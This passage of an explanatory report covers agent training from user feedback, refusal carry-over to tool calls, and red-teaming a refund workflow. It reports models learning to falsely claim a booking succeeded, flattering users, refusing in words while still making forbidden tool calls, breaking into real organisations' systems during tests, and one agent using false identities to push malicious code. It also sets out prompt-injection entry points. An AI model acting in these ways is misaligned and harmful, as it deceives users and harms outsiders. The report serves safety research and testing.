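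The argument fails when users can't see the fault. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip by asking about the weather in New York. A real traveller would eventually discover that there was no booking, but perhaps long after rating the conversation positively.

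Users may also like behaviour that is bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept the flattery in check. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the A/B test results were positive and OpenAI released it.

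OpenAI watched early use and user feedback, and began rolling the update back three days after finishing the release. That partly supports Cursor, since exposure to real users revealed the problem quickly. But the A/B test had also measured real users' reactions, and it had favoured the update.

Users can also approve of individual conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The researchers mostly measured potential rather than actual harm, and people who leave ratings may not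 be typical. But some users did later regret sending messages that Claude had written.

A reward based on users' behaviour may leave out other people's interests entirely. Some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues found contained complete scripts for romantic messages, including psychological manipulation tactics. The recipients of those messages could not rate the conversations. Similarly, a customer who receives a refund they aren't owed will probably be satisfied, even though the shop has lost money.

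Harm to a small group is especially hard to find in averages. Williams and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise those users from details about them and behaved properly with most of the others. If all those users switched from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up, overall approval would rise by two percentage points, which would look like an improvement in an A/B test.

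Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into training and using model judges to filter out harmful conversations. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. Their simulated users gave feedback that was deliberately easy to exploit, so the experiments don't measure how often a model would learn to manipulate real users. But the results show that developers can't rely on satisfied users to report manipulation.

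### What people's edits add

An edit is more informative than a rating because it shows what someone wanted as well as whether they were satisfied. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this extra information helps. People worked with an agent on research paper abstracts or charts. They could message it, change its plan, edit its output directly and revise the criteria for checking the work.

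The main comparison used recorded sessions from five people for each kind of work, with 20 tasks per person. A language model turned each person's actions into notes and procedures that the agent could read on later tasks. The agent's weights didn't change. The researchers then measured what share of the person's criteria the agent met on its first attempt, before receiving any help with that task.

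| What the agent learned from | Abstracts | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.8% | 66.4% |
| Written messages only | 81.9% | 68.0% |
| All actions | 84.9% | 75.6% |

Written messages alone produced about a quarter of the full gain on abstracts and about a sixth on charts. The smaller share for charts makes sense, because dragging a label to the right place is easier than describing where it should go. The comparison doesn't show which of the other actions mattered most. It may also overstate their value, because the researchers derived the grading criteria partly from people's edits, so an agent that learned from edits had better information about those criteria.

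In another part of the study, Wang and colleagues did change the weights, using DPO with the agent's first attempt as the rejected answer and the version after the person's corrections as the preferred one. The share of criteria met rose from 82.8% to 86.5% on abstracts and from 69.0% to 81.1% on charts. In early trials, a numerical reward worked less well because the agent rarely produced results good enough for training to reinforce. Cursor's written hints for Composer 2.5 address a similar weakness of numerical rewards.

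Tencent has used edits on a much larger scale. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes a code-completion tool with more than 10,000 daily users, who each make an average of 273 requests a day. The system tracks the part of the file where the model made a suggestion until the programmer moves on. It treats the code left there as what the model should have written, and a language model trims this code to a suitable length. The team trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on 50,000 such examples.

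Over five months, as the team improved the method, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A model can raise its acceptance rate by suggesting less, but the share of users' code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so suggesting less can't explain the whole gain. Dong and colleagues did find that the model became overly cautious when too many examples had no suggestion as the right response. With 50,000 examples, one such example for every ten others worked best.

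Code that stays in a file isn't necessarily good code. Dong and colleagues warn that programmers sometimes leave a quick hack in place, and training would then teach the model to write the hack. Programmers may also keep a security flaw they never noticed. Users also adapt to the system. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) points this out for recommender systems, whose recommendations can change what people prefer later. If programmers get used to Composer's style and stop correcting it, the Keep Rate will rise without any improvement in the model.

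### When feedback arrives hours later

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to do longer jobs in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer, but it should be clearer because the user will be judging a finished result and some hidden faults will have had time to appear. For example, a customer who responds after three days instead of three minutes knows whether the refund arrived, not only what the model told them.

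With fewer signals, each round has to cover more users or last longer. A programmer who responds to an edit every ten minutes would give 48 signals in an eight-hour day, but only two if an agent returned a finished job every four hours. Each signal also covers many more steps, so the developer again has to work out which steps deserve the credit. Dong and colleagues expect this to be a serious problem for projects that last days or weeks, where several of the model's suggestions may have contributed to the final code.

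The system also has to match feedback to the right run. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that searches the log for the event a reaction most likely concerns. If it finds no match, or has already counted that reaction, it records the feedback without using it for learning. Without such a rule, an angry message about a late parcel could lower the score of a correct refund.

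By the time feedback arrives, the model may have changed. At one version every five hours, a response after twelve hours could concern a model that Cursor has already replaced twice. Production systems can correct for this by recording the probability of each action when the model takes it, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes. A standard correction multiplies the run's contribution to the update by

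$$w = \prod_k \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_k \mid H_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid H_k)}$$

where $a_k$ is the model's output at step $k$ and $H_k$ is everything before it in the run. Runs that the new version would be less likely to produce count for less. But small differences multiply over a long run. If the new version is 10% less likely to take each of twenty steps, the weight is about 0.12, and if it is 10% more likely, the weight is about 6.7. A few runs can then dominate the update. Limiting the weights prevents this, but makes the correction less accurate.

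Cursor could release new versions less often, so that more of the feedback is about the current one, but it would then be slower to correct mistakes such as the two reward hacks. It would also need different regression tests, because the CursorBench tasks that Jain describes all finish within a single session. Cursor plans to adapt them to longer work, which will require cheaper grading and a way to reproduce tasks that depend on outside services.

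## Whether refusals learned in conversation carry over to tool calls

The feedback described so far mostly improves how well a model does its work. Developers also train models to decline harmful requests, and much of that training takes place in conversation.

Suppose somebody asks the shop to refund an order that belongs to another customer. A chatbot without tools can only write a reply, so if it declines, nobody gets a refund. In the workflow, one response from the model can contain a message, a tool call or both, and the harness executes the call regardless of the message. The model could write that it can't refund somebody else's order and call the refund tool in the same response. Anyone who read only the message would count this as a refusal.

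Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two models on 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. Neither model broke a rule when it could only write text. With tools, they broke the rules in up to 85% of cases, although the prompts and rules were the same and nobody was trying to trick them.

### Why words and calls can come apart

Refusal training makes sentences such as "I can't help with that" more probable after a harmful request. A tool call looks different, because it names a tool and gives its arguments in a fixed format. The prompt also differs, since it lists the tools and usually includes instructions to use them. If the training examples contain few tool calls, the model has to generalise from refusing in words to not making the call. A reward that scores only the words doesn't measure whether the model has learned to do this.

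In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) suggest that models choose their words and their tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the process that chooses words. In some of their runs, GPT-5.2 replaced personal details with "[REDACTED]" in its message while passing the real details to a tool. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, and some of their results limit it. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a run) made forbidden calls rarer in all six models they tested, so safety language does affect which calls models make.

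### Refusing and acting in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira tested some of the leading models of February 2026. They gave the models simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and requested data or actions that the rules forbade. Most requests used a known trick for getting around refusals. A program checked every tool call against the rules, and a separate check looked for a refusal in the final message.

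With the safety instructions in place, a model still refused in its message but had made a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs. All six models did this at least once. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call in 7.2% of its refusals under the same prompt and in 1.0% with the safety instructions.

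The final message comes after the tool calls, so some of these models may have fetched the data, detected the problem and then declined to pass the data on. That is a smaller failure than handing it over. For a payment, refusing in the final message is too late because the money has already been sent.

In 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs, its written reasoning acknowledged the risk before it made the call, according to a rough keyword classifier. In one run it identified an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to comply, but then requested four sets of production credentials on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. The harness blocked those requests, but a model that relies on such controls will make the same kind of request where there are no controls to block it.

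Blocking forbidden calls in the harness reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted those calls, though the experiment could have missed a difference smaller than about 10 points.

### The same request in chat and with tools

Other researchers give a model matching requests, first in chat and then with tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, ordinary tool use, and tool use with added pressure to comply. That gave 384 matched sets of harmful requests for each of five open models. A program checked for 20 forbidden actions, such as leaving out a required approval.

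| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, forbidden call with tools | Of those, forbidden call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The refusal rate in chat is a poor predictor of the other columns. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often, but Qwen made more than twice as many forbidden calls on requests it had refused. Most of the gap between chat refusals and tool calls appeared with ordinary tool prompts, and pressure added relatively little. Safety instructions narrowed the gap for every model, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

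The tool versions named specific tools and the chat versions didn't, so any difference between them could come partly from the wording. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) kept each harmful request the same and changed the instructions around it. It also added a condition in which the model could see the tools but had to answer in prose.

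| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible, told to answer in prose | Refused when told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
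| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |

Refusal rates fell in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Between 23% and 62% of each drop appeared as soon as the tools were visible, before anyone told the model to use them. A system prompt that described the model as an autonomous assistant, but supplied no tools, had little consistent effect.

The researchers used a model judge to score the chat answers and a program to score the tool runs. The program counted a run as a refusal unless the model being tested called one of the functions needed for the harmful task, so a model that did nothing, or gave a harmful answer in prose, still counted as refusing. This probably makes the gap between the two settings look smaller than it is.

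The size of the gap also depends on the kind of request. In a smaller test with 250 scenarios, Rodríguez and colleagues asked models to send someone's private information to a person not entitled to it. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of these requests in chat and 0.4% with a tool. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 34.0% and 29.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Signals inside the model

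A model could make a forbidden call because it fails to recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm and acts anyway. To investigate, researchers look at the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a prompt. Gupta and colleagues recorded them just before the model's first word of output. They averaged the activations over harmful chat prompts, did the same for benign ones, and took the direction from one average to the other:

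$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}, \qquad s = x \cdot \hat r$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one prompt, and $s$ measures how far $x$ lies in the harmful direction. Earlier research linked this direction to refusal, so the team treats $s$ as a refusal signal.

The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models (all but Llama). It also helped predict unsafe calls. When one run with an unsafe call and one without are picked at random, the unsafe run has the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

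The researchers then tested whether the weak signal was causing the calls. In each tool run, they reset the signal to its value for the matching chat prompt:

$$x' = x + (s_{\text{chat}} - s)\,\hat r$$

If the weaker signal explained the whole gap, strengthening it should have stopped the unsafe calls. It stopped 13% of them in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. In Gemma it stopped 90%, though Gemma had made only about 40 unsafe calls. Most of the stopped calls disappeared because the model no longer called any tool. At least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. Strengthening the signal further removed nearly all unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama, but it also removed 87% to 90% of the legitimate ones.

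The name "refusal signal" may overstate what this direction does. When Gupta and colleagues deleted it, Qwen and Gemma refused more chat requests instead of fewer. Rodríguez and colleagues built a direction from the same contrast between harmful and benign requests, but call it a harm direction. They also found lower values with tools, but the shift was no larger than along random directions. Part of the weakening may therefore be a general effect of putting tools in the prompt, which would help explain why reversing the weakening achieved so little.

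Rodríguez and colleagues think the models still recognise harm when tools are present but refuse only at a higher level of it. A direction calculated from chat prompts could separate harmful from benign requests with tools present, though somewhat less accurately in most models. But at the same measured level of harm, the models refused much less often with tools. The gap was largest for the third of requests with the lowest measured harm, where refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools. The researchers can't tell which stage of training produced the higher threshold.

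### When refusal training does carry over

None of these experiments changed the training, so they don't show whether more refusal training in text would reduce harmful calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested this on seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model had one tool, which fetched a web page. The harmful requests asked the model to use a given page for one of 296 harmful purposes, and the benign ones asked for a summary of the same page.

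Here too, before the extra training, the models wrote refusals alongside 33.6% of their harmful tool calls. The researchers then trained each model on 80 other harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 benign requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the training examples contained tools.

| Model | Harmful requests on which it called the tool, before and after | Benign requests on which it called the tool, before and after |
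|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 100% → 95.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 99.7% → 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 100% → 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 99.3% → 100% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% → 0% | 95.3% → 0% |

The first three rows are good evidence that refusals learned in text carry over at least partly to tool calls. These models learned only to decline in text, but their rate of harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 points, and they kept nearly all their legitimate calls. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but lost about a fifth of its legitimate ones. The last three runs failed because Qwen produced repeated tool-call markers and the other two models stopped using the tool.

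The researchers used one training recipe and ran it once per model, so a gentler recipe might have worked in some of the cases that failed. Fetching a page is a mild action, and the result might not hold for payments. Even in the successful cases, the models called the tool on 28% to 51% of harmful requests. Cartagena and Teixeira propose training on the calls themselves, with rewards based on a program that checks for forbidden calls. Nawal and colleagues want someone to compare that approach with refusal training in text, and with a mixture of both, using the same amount of training for each.

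### Refusing and being unable

A model refuses when it decides not to do something it could do. If a shop's model has no payment tool and writes "I can't issue refunds", it is stating a limit on what it can do, and it may issue the same refund once somebody connects the tool. An evaluator who counted the first answer as a refusal would wrongly conclude that the tool had undermined the model's safety training.

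Rodríguez and colleagues separated refusals from answers that cited only a lack of tools. In chat, Gemma-4-12B gave the second kind of answer to 44.5% of benign tasks. Counting those answers as refusals would make the model look extremely cautious. On harmful tasks, they made up at most about 5% of any model's chat answers, and the researchers didn't count them as refusals, so mistaking them for refusals can't explain the large gaps the researchers found.

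When tools are available, a low rate of forbidden calls can make a model look safer than it is, because a model that rarely uses tools will rarely misuse them. Command R had the lowest rate of forbidden calls in Gupta and colleagues' main comparison. But with ordinary tool prompts it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It used tools on 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. After Nawal and colleagues' training, Granite and Mistral-7B made no harmful calls but were useless as agents.

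Cartagena and Teixeira apply the same reasoning to Claude and conclude that its advantage was mainly tool avoidance. Under the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, against 21% to 33% for the other models, but it called no tool at all in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. The conclusion seems premature, because a proper refusal also involves no tool call, so leaving out those runs excludes the best refusals along with the inaction. Measuring how often the model calls the tools when the request is legitimate would distinguish the two.

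In Nawal and colleagues' tests, before the extra training, every model fetched the page for at least 95% of the benign summary requests, so a low rate on harmful requests wasn't due to inability. The answer matters as well as the tool call. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, but it often answered from its training instead, and 67.2% of all its responses were harmful, the third-highest rate.

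A model may also attempt something harmful and do it badly. When Rodríguez and colleagues let models work over several steps, Llama-3.1-8B fully completed the task in only 5.9% of the runs in which it called a harmful tool. This low rate should not reassure developers much, because a more capable replacement might be just as willing to attempt the task and able to complete it.

### Testing each request in pairs

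A chat evaluation can show whether a model recognises a request as harmful and what it will probably write when it has no tools, but not how often it will act on such requests when it has them. Of the eight models Rodríguez and colleagues tested, seven refused between 89% and 100% of harmful requests in chat, but between 10% and 79% when told to use tools.

The replacement is to give the model each forbidden request twice, once in chat and once with the tools, and calculate what Gupta and colleagues call conditioned divergence:

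$$D = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that lead to a forbidden call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Suppose the shop writes 200 refund requests that its policy forbids. The model declines 180 of them in chat, but when given the payment tool, it tries to issue refunds for 27 of those 180, so $D$ is 15%. The shop should also report forbidden calls on the other 20 requests, which $D$ leaves out. It also needs a matching set of 200 legitimate requests. If the model pays 190 of those, it is probably choosing which refunds to make, but if it pays only 20, a low number of forbidden payments means little because the model rarely issues refunds at all.

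The tool runs need separate scores for the message and the calls, because a refusal in the message doesn't show that the model withheld the payment. It also helps to run the chat version twice, because the model may refuse a borderline request one time and not the next. Some of $D$ would then be ordinary variation rather than an effect of the tools.

Both versions should use the instructions the model will have in deployment. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% to 73% of runs, depending on which of Cartagena and Teixeira's three system prompts it was given, so a result from one prompt may not hold after someone edits that prompt.

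## Red-teaming the workflow

The 200 forbidden refund requests test what the model does when a customer openly asks for a refund the policy forbids. The shop could also lose money if an outsider plants an instruction in a web page that the model reads while checking a claim, or if the model applies a manager's honest instruction too broadly.

People who red-team a single model look for a prompt that produces a bad answer. In a workflow, they need to look for a path through data, tools and permissions that leads to a harmful result, such as a payment to the wrong person. The model's messages along that path may be acceptable.

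Red-teaming grew out of Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teams should question plans as well as attack finished products, but that most AI red-teaming tests only the model. They recommend that red teams examine a system at seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement. At the design stage of the refund workflow, for instance, a red team could ask why the model needs a payment tool when it could fill in a form for the clerk.

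### Working backwards from a loss

A red team that starts from a list of known attacks will miss failures that need no attacker. System safety, a branch of engineering that shaped safety practice in aviation, starts from the losses people want to avoid. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the work of Nancy Leveson, one of the field's pioneers, to AI.

Losses in the refund workflow include money that the shop pays out but doesn't owe and refunds that customers never receive. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss when conditions around the system are at their worst. For example, the bank may have refunded an order that the harness still lists as unpaid. Nobody has lost anything yet, but if the harness tries again and the bank accepts the second request, the customer receives $480.

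This definition focuses on states that the shop can prevent. The shop can't guarantee that the bank's confirmations will arrive, but it can set a safety constraint, such as requiring that no order ever receives two refunds.

To enforce a constraint, a controller needs a goal that includes it, a way to observe the process, a way to act on it, and a model of how it works. In this workflow, the language model, the harness and the clerk share control of the payments. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when the controller's model of the process doesn't match reality, for example when the harness lists a paid order as unpaid. Dobbe gives four kinds of control error that can result.

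| Control error | Example in the refund workflow | Constraint that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| An unsafe action | The workflow pays on an order that belongs to another customer | Pay only on orders belonging to the customer who wrote |
| A missing action | The clerk approves a refund and nobody sends it | Alert a person if an approved refund hasn't gone out within a day |
| An action at the wrong time | The payment goes out before the clerk has decided | Pay nothing above $100 without a recorded approval |
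| An action that continues too long or stops too soon | The harness keeps retrying after the bank has paid | Pay each order once |

A red team can take each constraint in turn and try to make the workflow break it, by whatever route.

Leveson's first lesson is that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. The double payment shows why they aren't sufficient. The bank paid the amount requested, and the harness followed its rule of retrying a call that times out. That rule is sensible for looking up an order, but nobody had specified that payments need a different one. According to Leveson, nearly all the serious software accidents in the twenty years before her 2012 book came from flawed requirements like this, not coding errors. Reliable components aren't necessary either, since a policy search that often returns old documents does little damage if a program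 checks the document's date before any payment.

Leveson developed a formal version of this analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats software as a main source of hazards. Dobbe warns that the flexibility of AI systems makes it hard to write good constraints and process models for them. For the refund workflow, that is a reason to attach constraints to the payment tool wherever possible, because the tool does only one thing, while a constraint on the language model has to cover everything the model might write.

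### Where an attacker can get in

Some of these failures can be accidental or deliberate. In *SoK* (systematisation of knowledge), Dehghantanha (2026) classifies the ways an attacker can get into a workflow by the part they reach. The table applies a similar scheme to the shop.

| Entry point | Who might control it | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Anyone who can open a ticket | The ticket tells the model to ignore the refund policy |
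| Retrieved text | Anyone who can edit a page or document that the search covers | The model reads a false policy, or an instruction hidden in a real one |
| Tool results | An outside service, or someone who has taken it over | A parcel company's reply contains an instruction as well as a delivery date |
| Memory | Anyone whose words the model has saved | A note from one ticket changes decisions on later ones |
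| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier, or someone who tampers with an update | The description steers the model towards a harmful use of the tool |
| The reviewer | Anyone who influences what the clerk sees | The clerk approves a payment on the basis of a misleading summary |

Most of these routes rely on prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and its working material as one sequence of text. The harness can label the parts, but the model has learned to follow instructions wherever they appear, and nothing inside it guarantees that it will treat a web page purely as information. Dehghantanha reports that labels and reminders help but don't solve the problem, and advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

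A successful prompt injection lets the attacker use the workflow's permissions. A stranger who can only send text to the shop can't issue a refund, but the model can, so the stranger can move money by writing a ticket that tricks the model. The instruction may also arrive long before it takes effect. If the model saves part of a ticket in its memory on Monday, the harmful payment might follow on Thursday in a run that contains no suspicious ticket.

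Attackers can also combine steps that each look harmless. An attacker might use one ticket to get the model to save a new contact address for an order, then use a later ticket to get it to send the order details to the address on file. A tester who examines each tool call alone would probably pass both runs.

### Measures for a set of runs

Dehghantanha proposes several measures that a tester can calculate from logs. The Unsafe Action Rate (UAR) is the share of test scenarios in which the workflow takes an action that violates policy. The Policy Adherence Rate (PAR) is the share of executed actions that comply with policy:

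$$\mathrm{UAR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathbf 1\{\text{violation}(s)\}, \qquad \mathrm{PAR} = \frac{\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\mathbf 1\{\text{compliant}(a)\}}{|\mathcal A|}$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of scenarios, both benign and adversarial, and $\mathcal A$ is the set of all executed actions. The symbol $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shop runs five scenarios.

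| Scenario | Actions executed | Actions that broke policy |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary damage claim | 4 | 0 |
| A ticket with a hidden instruction to add $50 | 4 | 1 |
| A request for a refund on someone else's order | 3 | 2 |
| A web page with an instruction to skip the policy | 5 | 0 |
| A saved note that misstates the refund limit | 4 | 0 |

Two of the five scenarios contain a violation, so UAR is 40%. Of the 20 actions, 17 complied, so PAR is 85%.

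Both numbers can easily change without the workflow becoming any safer. If the model made 30 more harmless lookups in these runs, PAR would rise to 94%. If the tester added five ordinary claims that went well, UAR would fall to 20%. A tester should therefore report UAR separately for each kind of attack and for benign scenarios. Neither measure accounts for size, so a $1 overpayment counts the same as a $10,000 one.

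UAR also describes the whole workflow, not just the model. If the model tries to pay the extra $50 and the harness blocks the payment, the scenario contains no violation. That is the right way to count effects on the shop, but the tester should also log the blocked attempt.

The Retrieval Risk Score (RRS) concerns the documents that a search returns. Each document $d_i$ in a bundle $B$ gets a risk $r(d_i)$, based on signs such as an untrusted source or text phrased as a command. It also gets a weight $\alpha_i$ for how much the model relies on it, and the weights add up to one:

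$$\mathrm{RRS}(B) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\, r(d_i)$$

Three documents with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have a weighted average risk score of 0.29. Dehghantanha suggests requiring human approval or restricting the tools when the score is high. But the average can stay low when one dangerous document is mixed with several safe ones, and a single injected instruction may be enough for an attack. The shop would be wise to check the highest individual risk too.

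### What a success rate leaves out

Reports on model red-teaming often lead with an attack success rate. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), for example, reports a rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout. Such a rate measures how often particular attacks worked on a particular model, but a company can't learn from it what an attacker could do to its workflow.

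Suppose an injected instruction to issue an improper refund works in 5% of attempts. The risk at that success rate depends on the rest of the workflow. If the payment tool can send any amount to any account, one success could be very expensive. If the tool can refund only the card that bought the goods, and only up to their price, the attacker gets at most the goods for free, and the clerk still has to approve anything above $100. If the instruction works only from inside a policy document that only staff can edit, an outsider can't deliver it.

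An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts, so Dehghantanha recommends running each case several times and counting the attack as successful if any attempt works. A fixed list of prompts is also a weak test because real attackers change their wording after a failure. A developer who trains the model on the list can bring the attack success rate on those prompts close to zero while leaving every other wording untested.

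One of the proposed measures, Privilege-Escalation Distance, is the smallest number of links on the path from an untrusted input to a privileged action. A small refund has two links, from the ticket to the model and from the model to the payment tool. A large refund also goes through the clerk, which adds a third. The measure is crude because a clerk who approves everything without reading it adds as much distance as a careful one. Drawing the diagram is probably more useful than calculating the number, because it reveals routes that bypass the clerk.

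### When an ordinary request does the damage

Even if refusals carry over to tool calls, they can't help when the user's request is harmless. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, looked for ordinary requests that lead computer-use agents to do damage. In one case, a user asked the agent to set up a restricted account on a computer. After a small change in the request's wording, the agent turned on password login for the entire system, making it easier to break into.

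The researchers counted unsafe behaviour only if it departed from what the user wanted and the agent appeared to pursue it deliberately. They excluded mistakes, such as clicking "Delete" when the agent meant to click "Save", which better models will probably make less often. To tell deliberate behaviour from mistakes, they relied partly on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decision.

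The red-teaming began with 66 ordinary tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. A language model suggested plausible harms and small changes to the instructions that would make those harms more likely, which produced 361 starting points. An agent then tried the task. If it did nothing harmful, another model studied the run and rewrote the instruction, up to ten times. Other models rejected any wording that was unrealistic or asked for the harm outright.

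For the main tests, the researchers kept only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in repeated runs. The search found a wording that led to harm for 72.5% of the starting points when Claude 4.5 Haiku worked with core system tools, and for 60.8% when it worked across several applications. For OpenAI's agent Operator, the figures were 81.6% and 67.8%. The more capable Claude 4.5 Opus caused harm on about 86% of a sample of 120 starting points. For Haiku, about one starting point in ten led to harm that the automatic evaluator rated high or critical.

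The search shows that harmful wordings are often close to harmless ones, and a user has no way to know which is which. These figures don't measure how often agents do damage in everyday use, because the search was designed to find harmful wordings, and between 69% and 86% of its successes needed at least one rewrite.

The automatic evaluator also overcounted harms. Three researchers reviewed its verdicts and, by majority vote, confirmed 79.5% of the harms it had flagged and 49 of the 50 runs it had cleared. The gap was wider in some of the most severe cases. For one set of system tasks, the evaluator counted harm by Opus on 93.3% of starting points, and people confirmed it on 56.7%. The reviewers confirmed a harm only if the evaluator was also right about the user's intent and the agent's reasoning, so some of the rejected cases may still have involved damage.

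Jones and colleagues also tested 117 confirmed wordings on seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the wordings led to harm at least once. Vague requests to clean something up repeatedly caused harm because agents deleted more than the user intended.

A manager at the shop might write "clear last week's damage claims before the audit". The model could clear them by refunding them all, refusing them all or deleting the records. A red team for the workflow should test honest instructions like this one and check which of the shop's constraints the model breaks while trying to help.

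### Tests that harm outsiders

When a tester gets a chatbot to write something dangerous, the text normally stays with the tester. A workflow test needs tools that take actions, and if those tools are connected to the outside world, the test can hurt people who never agreed to take part. Testing refunds with the real payment tool would send real money, and testing the email tool might send messages to real customers.

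In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in evaluations from the same partner.

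Other developers had similar problems. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had also exploited a vulnerability during a test. In a statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access. The programmer Willison (2026) relays a report that Google had confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies, again in a test that Irregular ran. According to CyberScoop, Irregular acknowledged that it had unintentionally made internet access available in some of its tests. Evidently, one testing company's configuration errors can affect several developers.

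The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

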